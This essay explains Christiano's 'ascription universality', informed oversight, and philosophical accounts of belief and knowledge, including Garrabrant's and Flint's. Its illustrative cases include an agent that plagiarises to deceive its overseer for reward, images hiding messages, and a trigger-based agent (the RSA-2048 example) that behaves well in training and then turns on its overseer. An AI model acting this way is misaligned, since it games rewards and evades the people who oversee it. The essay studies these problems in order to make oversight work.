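# Ascribing beliefs to opaque computations and the definition of epistemic dominance

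## What is being asked when one says that a computation believes something?

People ascribe beliefs to machines as well as to each other. They say that a chess program "thinks" its king is safe, or that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. To ascribe a belief to a system is to say, based on its behaviour or inner workings, that it takes something to be true. How to do this became a technical problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. In January 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, tried to define what it would take for one reasoner to know everything that another computation knows. His definition compares beliefs, so it requires an account of what any program believes, including one that nobody understands.

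*Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) gives the example of a computation that starts with a training set of labeled images, searches through simple programs until it finds one that predicts the labels well, and then runs that program on a new image to output a label such as "dog". Nobody wrote the program, and nobody need know why it works. Yet it seems natural to say that the computation has learned more about the new image than the label it outputs. A simple classifier might "believe" that the image contains a particular curve that typically appears in pictures of dogs. A very sophisticated one might make long deductions about the scene from premises that held up on the training set.

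Christiano expects such beliefs to be accurate, at least in some respects, because the search selected the program for its success. Someone given the program without knowing how it was found would have no particular reason to trust it. The computation whose beliefs are in question is therefore the search and the program together.

### The informed oversight problem

Suppose that another system, or a team of people, has to judge the output of a program like this one and reward it accordingly. The judge can fail even if it is more intelligent than the program, because the program may rely on a fact that the judge lacks. Christiano's example is plagiarism. An overseer trains an agent to write original literature, and the agent copies its text from a single book. The agent has that book to hand, but the overseer would have to search through all books to find the source. The overseer sees a good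 story and gives it a high reward, and training reinforces the copying.

*Informed oversight*, an entry on the technical explanation website Arbital, describes the difficulty in general terms. The overseer wants the agent to choose an action *y* for which some measure of value *U*(*y*) is high, and gives it a reward for each action. If the reward is as good an estimate of *U*(*y*) as the agent could make, an agent that maximises its reward is also, as far as it can tell, maximising *U*. But the agent may have had thoughts while choosing *y* that the overseer never had.

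One of the entry's cases is a Sudoku puzzle. The agent solves it and hands in part of the solution, and the overseer wants to reward only partial grids that fit some complete solution. The overseer can produce solutions of its own, but most of them do not match the agent's fragment, so it cannot tell whether the fragment is any good. Another case concerns pictures of cats, which are valuable only if they carry no hidden message. An overseer that cannot detect hidden messages has to pay the same for every picture. The second case looks worse to me than the first would suggest to a casual reader,

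 because the Sudoku agent can simply show the rest of its grid, whereas no short proof exists that a picture is clean. There can only be a proof that it is not.

The obvious remedy is to let the overseer look at the agent's thinking as well as its output, but Arbital points out that the overseer must then understand something of how the agent works inside. If the agent is a program found by search, the overseer sees a great many numbers without knowing what they mean. Sharing the agent's data does not solve this either, since the overseer may see everything the agent sees and still miss what the agent infers from it. The notion of belief starts to become useful here, because checking whether the overseer has learned everything the agent has learned requires a way to say what the agent has learned. Christiano requires the overseer only to grasp the facts that the agent "knows", which is a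 narrower demand than reverse-engineering the agent completely.

He also argues semi-formally that meeting this demand would be enough, at least during training. Suppose the overseer rewards each action *a* with the value it expects the action to have, *r* = E[*U*(*a*)], based on its own beliefs, and the agent always takes the action with the higher reward. If the agent picks *a*₁ over *a*₂, then the overseer expects *a*₁ to be better. If we also trust the overseer's beliefs over the agent's and our own, then we too should expect *a*₁ to be better. This last assumption fails in the plagiarism case, because anyone who learned what the agent knew about its source would stop trusting the overseer's verdict.

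The argument covers only what the agent knows at the time. Christiano's companion post on worst-case guarantees considers an agent that behaves well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. It would behave perfectly throughout training. One can hardly say that it already "knows" it will turn on its overseer, so an overseer that shared all its beliefs might get no warning.

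The problem was known as informed oversight by 2016, when Taylor and colleagues (2016) made it one of eight research topics in an agenda for machine learning. Christiano returned to it in January 2019 with a group of five posts. In four of them he uses a property he calls universality, and in *Towards formalizing universality* he tries to define it. He deliberately chose the awkward name "ascription universality", partly to mark the definition as preliminary and partly to save better names for the better definitions he hoped would follow.

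### The parts of the proposal

Christiano writes C for the computation whose beliefs are in question. C can be any program or process: a chess engine, the training and later use of a neural network, even a large group of people among whom some ideas spread and others die out. C is *opaque* if nobody can explain why it works. A neural network can be opaque even to an engineer who can inspect every number in it. By contrast, if a program searches for proofs and keeps only those that a proof checker accepts, the person who wrote it has a reason to trust the results before seeing any track record.

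Christiano treats a set of beliefs as a table that lists every quantity one could ask about, with the value one expects each to have. For a yes-or-no question, the quantity is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, so its expected value is the probability of yes. The image labeller's table might have 0.97 beside "the picture shows a dog" and 2.3 beside "the number of animals in the picture". Because the list never ends, Christiano speaks of "infinite tables of numbers". Somebody else draws up the table to describe the program, which need not store any such table or contain anything resembling a sentence. The table is useful because one can compare it, entry by entry, with the table of a quite different system.

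An *ascription procedure* is a rule that takes a computation and returns such a table. Christiano's procedures are hypothetical, and he does not expect anyone to run them on a real program. He considers every "reasonable" procedure, meaning roughly one that does not do the hard work itself, and does not pick one as correct.

The other side of the comparison is A, a question-answering system. Its beliefs are whatever it answers. If A replies to a question about twin primes with "probably, though it's hard to be sure", that is its belief about twin primes. Christiano grants that this method would fail with a native Spanish speaker or someone who was lying, but he needs only a sufficient condition, for a system that somebody intends to use. No fixed A can match every computation, so he compares C with A[C], a version of A that has resources, or hints, suited to C.

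The comparison also needs a standpoint, so Christiano adds an observer, 𝔼, which is another table of expectations. The observer could be, for example, an engineer deciding whose answers to rely on. Very roughly, A[C] is better if the observer would keep trusting it no matter what the observer learned about both sets of beliefs.

Two candidates for A recur in this literature. The first is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In Christiano's description, quoted in Pace's *Humans Consulting HCH*, a human called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates what Hugh would say if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The second is debate, a training method from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two agents take turns making short statements about a question,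 and a human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information.

HCH matters because it is the ideal behind iterated amplification, a proposal for training an AI system to imitate a human who has copies of that system as assistants. Amplification and debate both seem to depend on the hope that enough people, organised well enough, can follow any reasoning that works. The image labeller gives reason to doubt this, because its reasoning works even though no person devised it or can explain it.

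### The older practice of ascribing beliefs to machines

McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. His reasons were practical. Even someone with a program's complete listing may be unable to observe its current state, and a simulation of the program in its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. A statement about what the program believes may still let them predict its behavior without using a computer.

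McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat with three possible beliefs: the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He adds that it has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo. He admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, but chose it because its simplicity shows what ascribing beliefs involves. The heating in his own house was a better example of why ascribing them is useful. When it grew too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Both hypotheses were wrong, because the cause was a stuck valve, but they still helped him work out where to look.

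The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the general strategy its usual name, the intentional stance. One treats an object as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in many cases is a believer in the fullest sense. McCarthy found Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental qualities very similar to his own, but thought Dennett credited chess programs with too much. In McCarthy's view, the programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general.

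Neither McCarthy nor Christiano relies on a claim about inner experience to justify ascribing beliefs. McCarthy deliberately ascribed mental qualities one at a time, so that a machine could have beliefs without having other mental qualities. Christiano assumes even less about belief. A reader of his post asked whether a program that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition, or whether a program that converts GIF images to JPEG has a view on which format is better. Christiano replied that he was not assuming "any fact of the matter" about what beliefs a system has. On his account, the only question is which procedures for ascribing beliefs count as reasonable.

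Christiano is more generous than McCarthy in ascribing beliefs because his purpose is different. McCarthy meant to be conservative about ascribing any particular quality, since an engineer diagnosing a fault wants one good description of the machine. Christiano wants a standard that an overseer has to meet. If he leaves out a reasonable way of describing the agent, the overseer may miss whatever that description would have revealed. So he includes descriptions that he calls "kind of crazy", and requires A[C] to compete with them all.

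### Why beliefs and not knowledge

People would ordinarily describe the worry about oversight in terms of knowledge, saying that the agent knows where its story came from and the overseer does not. Christiano considers two approaches that stay closer to this description. The first compares how much empirical information each reasoner has about the world. But he is mainly interested in reasoners that draw different inferences from the same data, and counting their observations would not capture that difference. The second compares what the two reasoners know. He rejects it because he has "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief".

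Defining epistemic dominance without appealing to knowledge has a drawback. Imagine two short programs, one that always prints that P equals NP and one that always prints that it does not. (This is an open problem. Roughly, P equals NP if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.) One of the programs is right, but nobody would call an overseer ignorant for failing to match it, since the program did nothing to work out its answer. A definition in terms of knowledge would exclude both programs, because knowledge requires more than a true belief. It also requires something like a good reason, though philosophers have long disagreed about exactly what.

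In Christiano's definition the observer does this job. 𝔼 has no grounds for trusting either of the two programs over the other, so A does not have to account for the lucky one. 𝔼 does have grounds for trusting the image labeller, because its program was found by a search that tested candidates against real data. Observers with different beliefs may therefore reach different verdicts. Christiano regards this dependence on the observer as an artefact of his approach. He is optimistic that a better definition would avoid it, probably by tackling justified belief directly, but he sees no immediate way to begin. Philosophers have long worked on similar problems, but he does not think they have made enough progress for his purposes. For now, the word "believes" excludes very little, and much depends on which procedures one allows for drawing up the tables.

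## How could beliefs be read off a computation?

Christiano finds A's beliefs by asking A. He accepts many ways of finding C's beliefs, and *Towards formalizing universality* lists four kinds as examples.

### Asking A

Christiano suggests asking the questions in English with compound terms of any length, so a single question could be too long for anyone to read. Judging A's beliefs by its answers may underestimate what it believes, because A might hold information that never appears in them. But an overseer who relies on A can use only the information in its answers. If A's memory contains the title of the plagiarised book but its answers never include it, the overseer still rewards a copied story.

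Some beliefs may be impossible to express in the chosen language. Christiano replies that such a belief, combined with A's other beliefs, can still have consequences that the language can express. Suppose A has discovered an illness that no doctor has described. Nobody can ask about it by name, but A's forecasts for particular patients may make sense only if A believes the illness exists, which would let an observer infer the belief.

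### Asking C

The same method works for some computations C. We can write a question in an encoding that C accepts, run C, translate the output back into an answer, and take that answer at face value, as with A.

One can also ask which beliefs about other matters would explain C's answers. Suppose a medical program predicts that a patient will have a fever on Monday, none on Tuesday, and another on Wednesday, but has no output for the name of a disease. A doctor might still say the program believes the patient has malaria, which can cause a fever every second day. Christiano calls such facts latent, meaning that C's answers seem to depend on them even though nobody asked about them.

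Taking C's answers at face value assumes that its outputs are answers to the questions and that the encoding is right. Searching for latent beliefs also requires a theory of how C's beliefs produce its answers. The doctor, for example, assumes that the program reasons from diseases to symptoms. If the program only continues the pattern in the temperature chart, then the diagnosis is the doctor's and not a belief of the program.

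### Asking what would make C's choices sensible

Many programs make choices instead of answering questions. A chess program, for example, receives a position and returns a move. Christiano suggests assuming that the program is trying to win and working out what it must believe for the move to be a good one. If it is playing white and avoids a tempting line of play, one might conclude that it believes black would win that line. Its moves in many positions might yield a general rule, such as "a pawn is worth 3 tempi", where a tempo is roughly the advantage of one extra turn.

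The interpreter must supply a goal for this procedure. Christiano mentions that one could also treat the program as trying to look like a human player, in which case the same moves would reveal beliefs about what a human would do. One can even treat its avoidance of illegal moves as evidence of beliefs about the rules of chess. The moves alone may not determine which goal is right.

The interpreter also has to decide how competent C is. When the program loses its queen, it may have believed that the sacrifice would help it win, or it may have seen the danger and chosen badly. The method yields definite beliefs only if the interpreter assumes, as in Dennett's intentional stance, that the program chooses well given what it believes.

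### Looking at one condition or one part

A computation need not have a single consistent set of beliefs. Christiano imagines a question-answering system that appears to be bilingual but gives different answers in Spanish and in English. One can draw up one table based only on what the system does when the question is in Spanish, and another for English, instead of averaging the two sets of answers or declaring one of them false.

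One can apply the method used for the chess moves to a part of C, with a different goal. Suppose a chess program contains a routine that arranges data in memory so that the program can quickly fetch whatever it needs next. If the routine places two items side by side, one can ascribe to it the belief that the program will need them together, since that would make the placement sensible. The program as a whole may make no choice that reveals this belief.

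Someone has to choose the condition or decide what counts as the part, and each choice may add another table. In the plagiarism case, the agent as a whole presents itself as a writer, while a routine inside it copies passages from a book. A separate table for that routine is useful because an overseer would want to know what it "knows".

Christiano expects the various procedures to disagree about people as well as programs. The procedures also apply to very simple programs. When one reader asked for a simple, transparent algorithm with beliefs, another suggested that quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, believes that 5 is less than 6.

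### Asking what C would have done if the facts were different

Christiano's remaining procedure is to look for facts on which C's behaviour depends. It requires neither questions nor a goal. His example is a program that prints 1 when given the number 113327. If it would have printed 0 had 113327 been composite (a product of two smaller whole numbers), we may conclude that the program "knows" that 113327 is prime.

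The number 113327 is prime, so a program that prints 1 for every input gives the right output. Nobody would credit that program with knowing anything about primes, since it would have printed 1 even if the number were composite. Another program divides its input by every whole number from 2 up to the input's square root, and prints 1 only if there is always a remainder. For 113327 it has to go as far as 336. If the number were composite, it seems, this program would have found a factor and printed 0.

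Christiano extends the idea to degrees of belief. If the program would only probably have printed 0, it knows that 113327 is "probably prime".

One can often check such claims about the physical world by experiment. McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on in a cold room, and somebody can warm the room to find out what it would have done in a warm one. No experiment can make 113327 composite, because that is logically impossible, yet the procedure depends on what would follow if it were. This kind of supposition is a *logical counterfactual*, which philosophers also call a *counterpossible*. Christiano said that he was not clear whether this procedure could be made precise.

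Running C on other numbers does not avoid the problem, because it changes the input and not the facts of arithmetic. A program could print 1 if its input is 113327 and 0 otherwise. It would print 0 for every composite number, yet its author may have picked 113327 at random. A different program might check 113327 correctly but crash on any number above a million. Tests on other inputs would favour the first program, whose answer for 113327 was a lucky guess, over the second, which calculated it.

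Suppose instead that one tries to imagine the impossible case in detail. If 113327 were composite, it would have a factor, perhaps 7. But 7 times 16189 is 113323, which leaves a remainder of 4. For 7 to be a factor, some other fact of arithmetic would have to change, and the program uses arithmetic to do its divisions. There is no obvious way to decide which facts should change. Worse, in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so from the assumption that 113327 is composite one can prove both that the program prints 0 and that it prints 1.

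### Why the usual accounts of "would have" fail here

Even ordinary counterfactuals need some care. *Decision theory*, a post about how an agent can reason about actions it does not take, quotes the example of a piece of butter that somebody ate yesterday and nobody had ever heated. If an "if ... then" sentence were true whenever its first half is false, it would be true both that the butter would have melted if heated to 150°F and that it would not have melted.

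The standard philosophical account handles the butter by considering the possible worlds most like ours in which someone heats it. The butter melts in those worlds, but no possible world contains a composite 113327. *Counterpossibles in Science* (2016) points out that the standard account makes every counterfactual with an impossible first half vacuously true, which conflicts with people's intuitions about many of them.

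This would ruin Christiano's procedure, because every program would count as knowing all of mathematics. "If 113327 had been composite, the program would have printed 0" would be true both of the program that does the divisions and of the program that always prints 1. The same reasoning works for any other theorem, because a theorem cannot be false.

Researchers who study decisions by machines encountered logical counterfactuals for a different reason. When a deterministic program chooses between two actions, its code determines which one it takes. To compare the actions, the program has to suppose that it takes the one it won't choose, which contradicts its code. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argued that a decision theory for intelligent agents embedded in their environments needs counterpossibles, and discussed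 one approach based on graphical models and another on proof search. Later theories also need counterpossibles. Under functional decision theory, as Kocurek describes it in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, an agent should consider what would happen if its decision algorithm produced a different output.

Vacuous truth can cause practical problems here. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes an agent that becomes sure of its action before acting. It can then prove that if it took any other action, something terrible would follow, because the "if" part is false. So it takes the action it was sure of, and its certainty turns out to be correct for no good reason.

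The same post proposes imagining a different program in the agent's place, rather than the same program with a different output. This avoids the contradiction, since it is coherent to suppose different source code. It helps little with the primality example, where the impossible supposition is that a prime number is composite, because replacing the program does not change the number.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* offers a more promising idea, which is to treat some logical counterfactuals as relative to an imagined state of knowledge, constructed by erasing information. In Christiano's example, we would imagine a mathematician who understands C's code but does not yet know whether 113327 is prime. If someone told her that it was composite, she would expect the program that does the divisions to print 0 and the program that always prints 1 to print 1, as desired.

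The beliefs ascribed to C depend, however, on what the mathematician is allowed to remember. Suppose that C looks up 113327 in a long list of primes, and that she considers the case where the number is composite. If she knows that the list was carefully compiled but has not read it, she will expect the number to be missing and C to print 0. If she has just seen 113327 on the list, she will expect C to print 1 and conclude that the list contains a mistake. So whether C "knows" that the number is prime depends on whether we erase her memory of the list.

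### Garrabrant's definition of knowledge as freedom

Christiano refers readers of the primality example to another approach in *Knowledge is Freedom*, a post by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that was online by February 2018. Garrabrant asks what an agent can do with a fact. If you know whether the sky is blue, you can press a red button if it is and a green button if it is not. If you do not know, you can still press either button, but you cannot carry out that plan.

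The definition has four ingredients:

- A *policy* is a complete plan. It assigns an action *p*(*e*) to every environment *e* that the agent might be in.
- *P* is the set of policies that the agent could implement.
- A *fact* consists of a set *F* of possible answers and a map φ, which takes each environment *e* to the answer φ(*e*) that is correct there. For the colour of the sky, *F* contains "blue" and "not blue".
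- A *conditional policy* combines policies according to the fact. For every answer *f* in *F*, choose a policy *c*(*f*) from *P*. The combined policy is *p*꜀(*e*) = *c*(φ(*e*))(*e*). In words: find the answer that is correct in the present environment, take the policy chosen for that answer, and do what it prescribes.

The agent *knows* the fact if *P* is closed under these combinations, meaning that *p*꜀ is in *P* for every possible choice of *c*.

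Suppose *P* contains only "always press red" and "always press green". Combining them can give "red if the sky is blue, otherwise green", which is not in *P*, so the agent does not know whether the sky is blue. If *P* also contains that policy and its reverse, "green if the sky is blue, otherwise red", then every combination of the four policies is already in *P*, so the agent knows whether the sky is blue.

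#### Agents that know everything

Garrabrant noticed that the definition has the odd consequence that an agent with only one possible action knows everything. The proof works for any agent with a single available policy. Let *P* = {*p*}, and take any fact. A conditional policy *c* assigns a member of *P* to each answer *f*. The only member is *p*, so *c*(*f*) = *p* for every *f*, and therefore *p*꜀(*e*) = *p*(*e*) in every environment *e*. The combined policy is *p*, which is in *P*, so the agent knows the fact. Since the fact was arbitrary, the agent knows all facts.

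The definition is hard to apply to a program because, in the most literal sense, a deterministic program has exactly one policy, the one in its code. A program that always prints 1 would then know whether 113327 is prime and who won the battle of Waterloo. To avoid this, one has to say which other policies the program *could* have implemented, and Garrabrant admits that he does not know what "could" means here.

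A commenter argued that an agent with only one action, such as pressing red, can never demonstrate what it knows, and proposed an extra condition to exclude such agents. For any two different answers *f*₁ and *f*₂, there must be an environment where *f*₁ is correct, an environment where *f*₂ is correct, and a policy in *P* that acts differently in the two.

The new condition still allows some agents with a single policy. Suppose an agent's only option is to press red on Mondays and green on all other days. Some Mondays have a blue sky and some Tuesdays do not, and the agent acts differently on those two days, so the new condition holds. Closure holds trivially, as before, so the agent still "knows" whether the sky is blue without ever looking up. One could instead require *P* to contain both "always press red" and "always press green". Closure would then force *P* to include policies that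 do depend on the sky. But a program with fixed code does not have both of those options, unless one again explains in what sense it could have done something else.

Mathematical facts cause a further difficulty. If the environments are all logically possible, 113327 is prime in every one. The map φ then always gives the answer "prime", and any conditional policy reduces to the policy chosen for that answer, which is already in *P*. Every agent would therefore count as knowing that the number is prime, whatever its options. Preventing this requires including environments in which 113327 is composite. A reply in the comments on the post suggests treating the environments as possibilities from the agent's point of view, and "could" as whatever some underlying process of proof has not ruled out. On that reading, 113327 could be composite until the agent has done the arithmetic, which resembles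 the case of the mathematician with her memory erased.

#### Why no agent knows its own action

The definition also limits self-knowledge. Suppose the agent is part of its environment, so that its own action is one of the facts about that environment. Suppose too that it could always press either red or green.

Let *c* assign "always press green" to the answer "I press red", and "always press red" to every other answer. The combined policy requires the agent to press green in environments where it presses red, and to press red in environments where it does anything else. Assuming an agent cannot implement a contradictory policy, this one is not in *P*. So *P* is not closed, and the agent does not know its own action.

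The proof requires the agent to have at least two actions. An agent with only one action knows everything, including what it will do. Garrabrant finds this suggestive because it connects having a choice with being uncertain about what one will choose.

#### Partial knowledge

Christiano's "probably prime" has a counterpart in Garrabrant's scheme. An agent may know a proxy fact that agrees with the fact of interest in all but a few environments, and it can usually act correctly by relying on the proxy. Garrabrant also considers agents that know only a coarser fact, such as whether a number is odd or even, and agents that learn a fact after their first action.

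In one of his cases, an agent has limited time to think. A number from 1 to 4 is hidden, and the agent can work out whether it is odd or whether it is greater than 2, but not both, before it has to act. It has more options than an agent that can only find out whether the number is odd, yet by the definition it does not know whether the number is odd. Closure would require it to be able to follow one plan if the number is odd and another if it is even. When both plans depend on whether the number is greater than 2, it lacks the time to do this. So a program could gain an ability and, by the definition, lose knowledge. This seems a serious problem, since all real computations have limited time.

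### Looking for knowledge in the physics of a system

Garrabrant begins with an agent that has options. Alex Flint, then an independent researcher, wanted a definition that did not assume an agent. In a sequence of six posts, *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) imagined a closed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Someone points to a region of the container and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asked how one could test this claim using only the physics of the container.

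A trained system might learn more than its makers expected. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, might build up a detailed understanding of the people in its household. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) explains that questioning the system doesn't help if one fears that it is deliberately deceiving its overseers. He therefore looked for knowledge in the mechanism itself. He tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

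A measure of a region's knowledge must not depend on how the region represents what it knows. The simplest proposal was that a region gains knowledge as it comes to resemble its surroundings. This fails for a map of a coast stored in a computer's memory, which looks nothing like the coast.

#### Mutual information

The obvious candidate is mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. For two quantities X and Y it is

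I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

Here H is entropy, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify something. Suppose that finding an object in the container normally takes ten questions, but only three after reading the computer's memory. The memory and the object's position then share seven bits of mutual information. The mutual information is the same whether the computer stores the position as coordinates, as a picture, or in a format that nobody recognises.

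Flint objects that almost everything has mutual information with almost everything else. His example is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the Earth strikes the rock, and each photon can disturb the atoms on its surface, so in time the rock acquires an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs. Someone able to measure every atom might in principle recover some of it, but we would hardly say that the rock knows anything about people. Similarly, the light that enters a computer's camera also falls on the computer's casing, so by this measure the casing also learns where the object is.

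If Christiano allowed mutual information as a way of ascribing beliefs, the beliefs decoded from the rock's surface would be accurate, because they would come from traces of real events. A[C] would then have to know everything that anyone could recover from those traces, however much work the decoding took. His informal condition that the ascription must not do the hard work itself would have to exclude cases like this.

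Measured by mutual information, a rock has knowledge of human affairs, but no program can have knowledge of mathematics. 113327 is certain to be prime, so the entropy of that fact is zero, and nothing can have more than zero bits of mutual information with it. The program that does all the divisions therefore scores the same as the program that always prints 1.

One reader, duck_master, was willing to accept that the rock has knowledge. On this view, what an object knows depends on how much detail we describe it in. The rock described atom by atom knows about human affairs, while the rock described as an ordinary solid object knows only things like its composition and its larger cracks. Another reader asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, and duck_master answered that only knowledge of particular facts can be absent.

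Flint agreed that the information is there in the rock, but said he wanted to detect something closer to readiness for action. He would not worry much if he found that his vacuum cleaner had stored videos of people, but he might switch it off if it had developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. The videos may contain all the data needed to develop that understanding, but nobody has yet developed it.

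#### Stored data and useful models

Flint next tried to exclude information that is hard to retrieve. In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, he groups the detailed physical states of a system into larger classes, so that the present class is enough to predict the next. For example, the electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in many ways, but an engineer can predict what a computer will do from whether each cell is "high" or "low". Flint proposed counting only the mutual information between these larger classes in one region and the detailed state of the whole system. Computer memory and the sequence of bases in DNA would still count, but stray damage to a rock's surface no longer would.

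A camera that records everything is a counterexample to this definition. Its recordings have at least as much mutual information with the surroundings as any model derived from them, because processing the recordings adds no new observations. The model will usually have less, because a good model leaves out detail. Under the definition, replacing the recordings with the model would then be a loss of knowledge. Christiano declined to compare reasoners by their empirical information for much the same reason.

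A reader found a second fault, which Flint conceded. Flint's formula uses the mutual information between the memory and the detailed state of the whole system, which includes the memory. The detailed state therefore fixes the memory's contents exactly, so the mutual information is just the entropy of the memory. Taken literally, the formula would score a disk full of random digits as highly as an encyclopaedia of the same length.

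#### Knowledge as commitment

The last attempt is based on action instead of information. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, observes that an agent becomes more sensitive to its surroundings after learning about them. His example is a computer-driven go-kart that sees a right turn ahead and plans for it. If we froze the world just as the kart entered the turn, replaced the right turn with a left one, and let the world run again, the kart would take the left turn worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along, because it would already have committed to going right. The difference in performance measures what the kart had learned.

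A simpler kart drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects a little, and carries on. The swap makes no difference to it, so it had learned nothing about the turn. Adding a hard drive that records every sensor reading doesn't change this result, because the kart never uses the recordings. Unlike mutual information, the test therefore matches the intuition that the recording kart has learned less than the kart that plans.

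The swap is the same kind of counterfactual as Christiano's, but it concerns a physical fact that an experimenter can change, the position of a bend in a racetrack. The test therefore does not transfer to the kart's arithmetic, or to any program whose achievement is working out a theorem.

The go-kart test also fails for knowledge that nobody uses. A ship's crew draw an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone acts on the map. No performance depended on the map, so by this test the crew had learned nothing about the coast. Flint finds this unacceptable, because anyone who had boarded the ship could have seen the map taking shape. Similarly, he would want to know that the vacuum cleaner had built a model of human psychology even if it never acted on that model.

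Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, suggested that people count the map as knowledge because they expect someone to be able to read maps. If so, whether an object contains knowledge depends on who might read it as well as on the object itself. John Wentworth's comment on the same post is closer to Garrabrant's approach. He proposes modeling an agent as free to choose a separate action for every possible state of the world, with ignorance as a constraint on that freedom. For example, a medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat both the same way. A sheet of paper whose symbols differ according to the iron would let him treat them differently.

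On this approach the sailors do know the coast, because the map lets them choose a course that depends on it, whether or not they ever do so. But Flint also imagines that the ship is heading into a storm that the crew don't know about and that is certain to destroy it. To say that they know the coast, one must then say that they *could* have steered by the map, even though they were never going to get the chance.

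## What does it take for one set of beliefs to dominate another?

Suppose someone has applied one of these procedures to C to get a table of expectations, and has asked A for another. The obvious way to compare the two tables is to check every entry against the facts, and to call A better informed if all its estimates are closer to the truth than C's.

*Towards formalizing universality* rejects this standard as unachievable. If two reasoners differ only in that one has learned an extra true fact, the better-informed one will still almost certainly do worse on some question. Suppose a die shows a 2, but nobody has seen it. Bob gives each face a probability of 1/6. Ann has learned that the number is even, so she gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each. Ann knows more than Bob, but she gives the false claim "it is a 4 or a 6" a probability of 2/3, while he gives it 1/3. Her estimate of the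 number, 4, is also further from 2 than his estimate of 3.5.

The same thing happens whenever an update leaves some uncertainty, because ruling out some possibilities makes the others more probable, including any false ones that remain. And a program that printed "2" for every roll would beat both Ann and Bob this time without having learned anything.

Christiano therefore compares the two tables from the standpoint of the observer, 𝔼, who has beliefs about what each table contains but may not have seen either.

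### The formula

Let 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² be two sets of beliefs. 𝔼¹ *dominates* 𝔼² with respect to 𝔼 if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ.

The vertical bar means "given that", and Φ is a piece of information about the two tables. The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ, and the right side is its estimate of the entry for X in 𝔼¹ after learning Φ. The two sides must be equal for every such Φ.

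Let X be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it does not. The observer learns that the chance of rain is between 0.69 and 0.71 under 𝔼¹, and between 0.19 and 0.21 under 𝔼². The right side must then lie between 0.69 and 0.71, so the left side must too. The observer therefore puts the chance of rain at about 0.7, regardless of the lower figure under 𝔼².

𝔼² appears only inside Φ, so the formula doesn't compare the two tables directly. If 𝔼² contained something useful that 𝔼¹ lacked, the observer could learn it through some Φ and would change its estimate of X. The estimate in 𝔼¹ would not change to match, so the equation would fail.

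X is *bounded* if it always stays within some fixed limits. If X is unbounded, its expectation may not exist, or may be infinite, as with a prize that doubles each time a coin lands heads.

Christiano uses "nice" to mean roughly that Φ is simple to define and "open in the product topology". A property of the tables is open if, whenever the tables have it, approximate values of finitely many entries are enough to confirm this. For example, "the entry for rain is above 0.69" is open, but "the entry for rain is exactly 0.7" is not, because no approximate value could confirm it. "Every entry is above 0.1" is not open either, because confirming it would require checking infinitely many entries. It is nearly right to say that a nice property depends on only finitely many expectations. An exception is "some entry is above 0.9", which is open even though nobody can say in advance which entry to check.

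The condition is there because X may depend on the tables. Suppose X is 1 if 𝔼¹'s estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. An observer who learns that the estimate is below one half knows that X is 1, but the right side of the formula is below one half, so the equation fails. It also fails if the observer learns that the estimate is above one half, because X is then 0 and the right side is above one half. Both pieces of information are open properties, so restricting Φ to open properties does not remove the paradox. One would probably have to restrict X as well. Christiano acknowledges that such quantities are tricky, and calls continuity in the product topology only the minimum plausible condition for avoiding a paradox. He is not sure that his formula is exactly right.

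### An example with prime numbers

Suppose someone picks an odd number near 113,327, and X is 1 if it is prime. Near a large number N, about one in every ln N whole numbers is prime. Here ln N is about 11.6, and every prime of this size is odd, so the chance that X is 1 is about 2/11.6, or 0.17. The observer knows this chance but cannot do the divisions needed to check whether the number is prime.

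Program C labels numbers as prime or composite and is right 95% of the time on each kind. For a given number, C prints "prime", but A ignores C and reports a 0.17 probability that the number is prime. Out of 10,000 numbers with a 0.17 chance of being prime, about 1,700 are prime. C prints "prime" for 1,615 of those and for 415 of the 8,300 composites. So when C prints "prime", it is right about 80% of the time (1,615 out of 2,030).

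An observer who learns both answers therefore moves to about 0.80. The left side of the formula is then 0.80 and the right side is 0.17, so A does not dominate C. Both sides were 0.17 before the observer learned anything about C, so the formula needs Φ to reveal the fault in A.

A could instead use C's answer, reporting 0.80 when C prints "prime" and 0.01 when C prints "composite". (Of the 7,970 numbers that C labels composite, 85 are prime.) The observer would give the same probabilities, so A would pass this test. If A reported 0.99 whenever C printed "prime", it would fail, because the observer would still assign 0.80. The formula thus requires A to take account of C and to report probabilities that the observer would adopt unchanged.

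A does not have to use C's output if it can do better alone. Suppose A divides the number by every possible factor and finds none. An observer who trusts A's arithmetic will be sure that the number is prime even after learning that C printed "composite".

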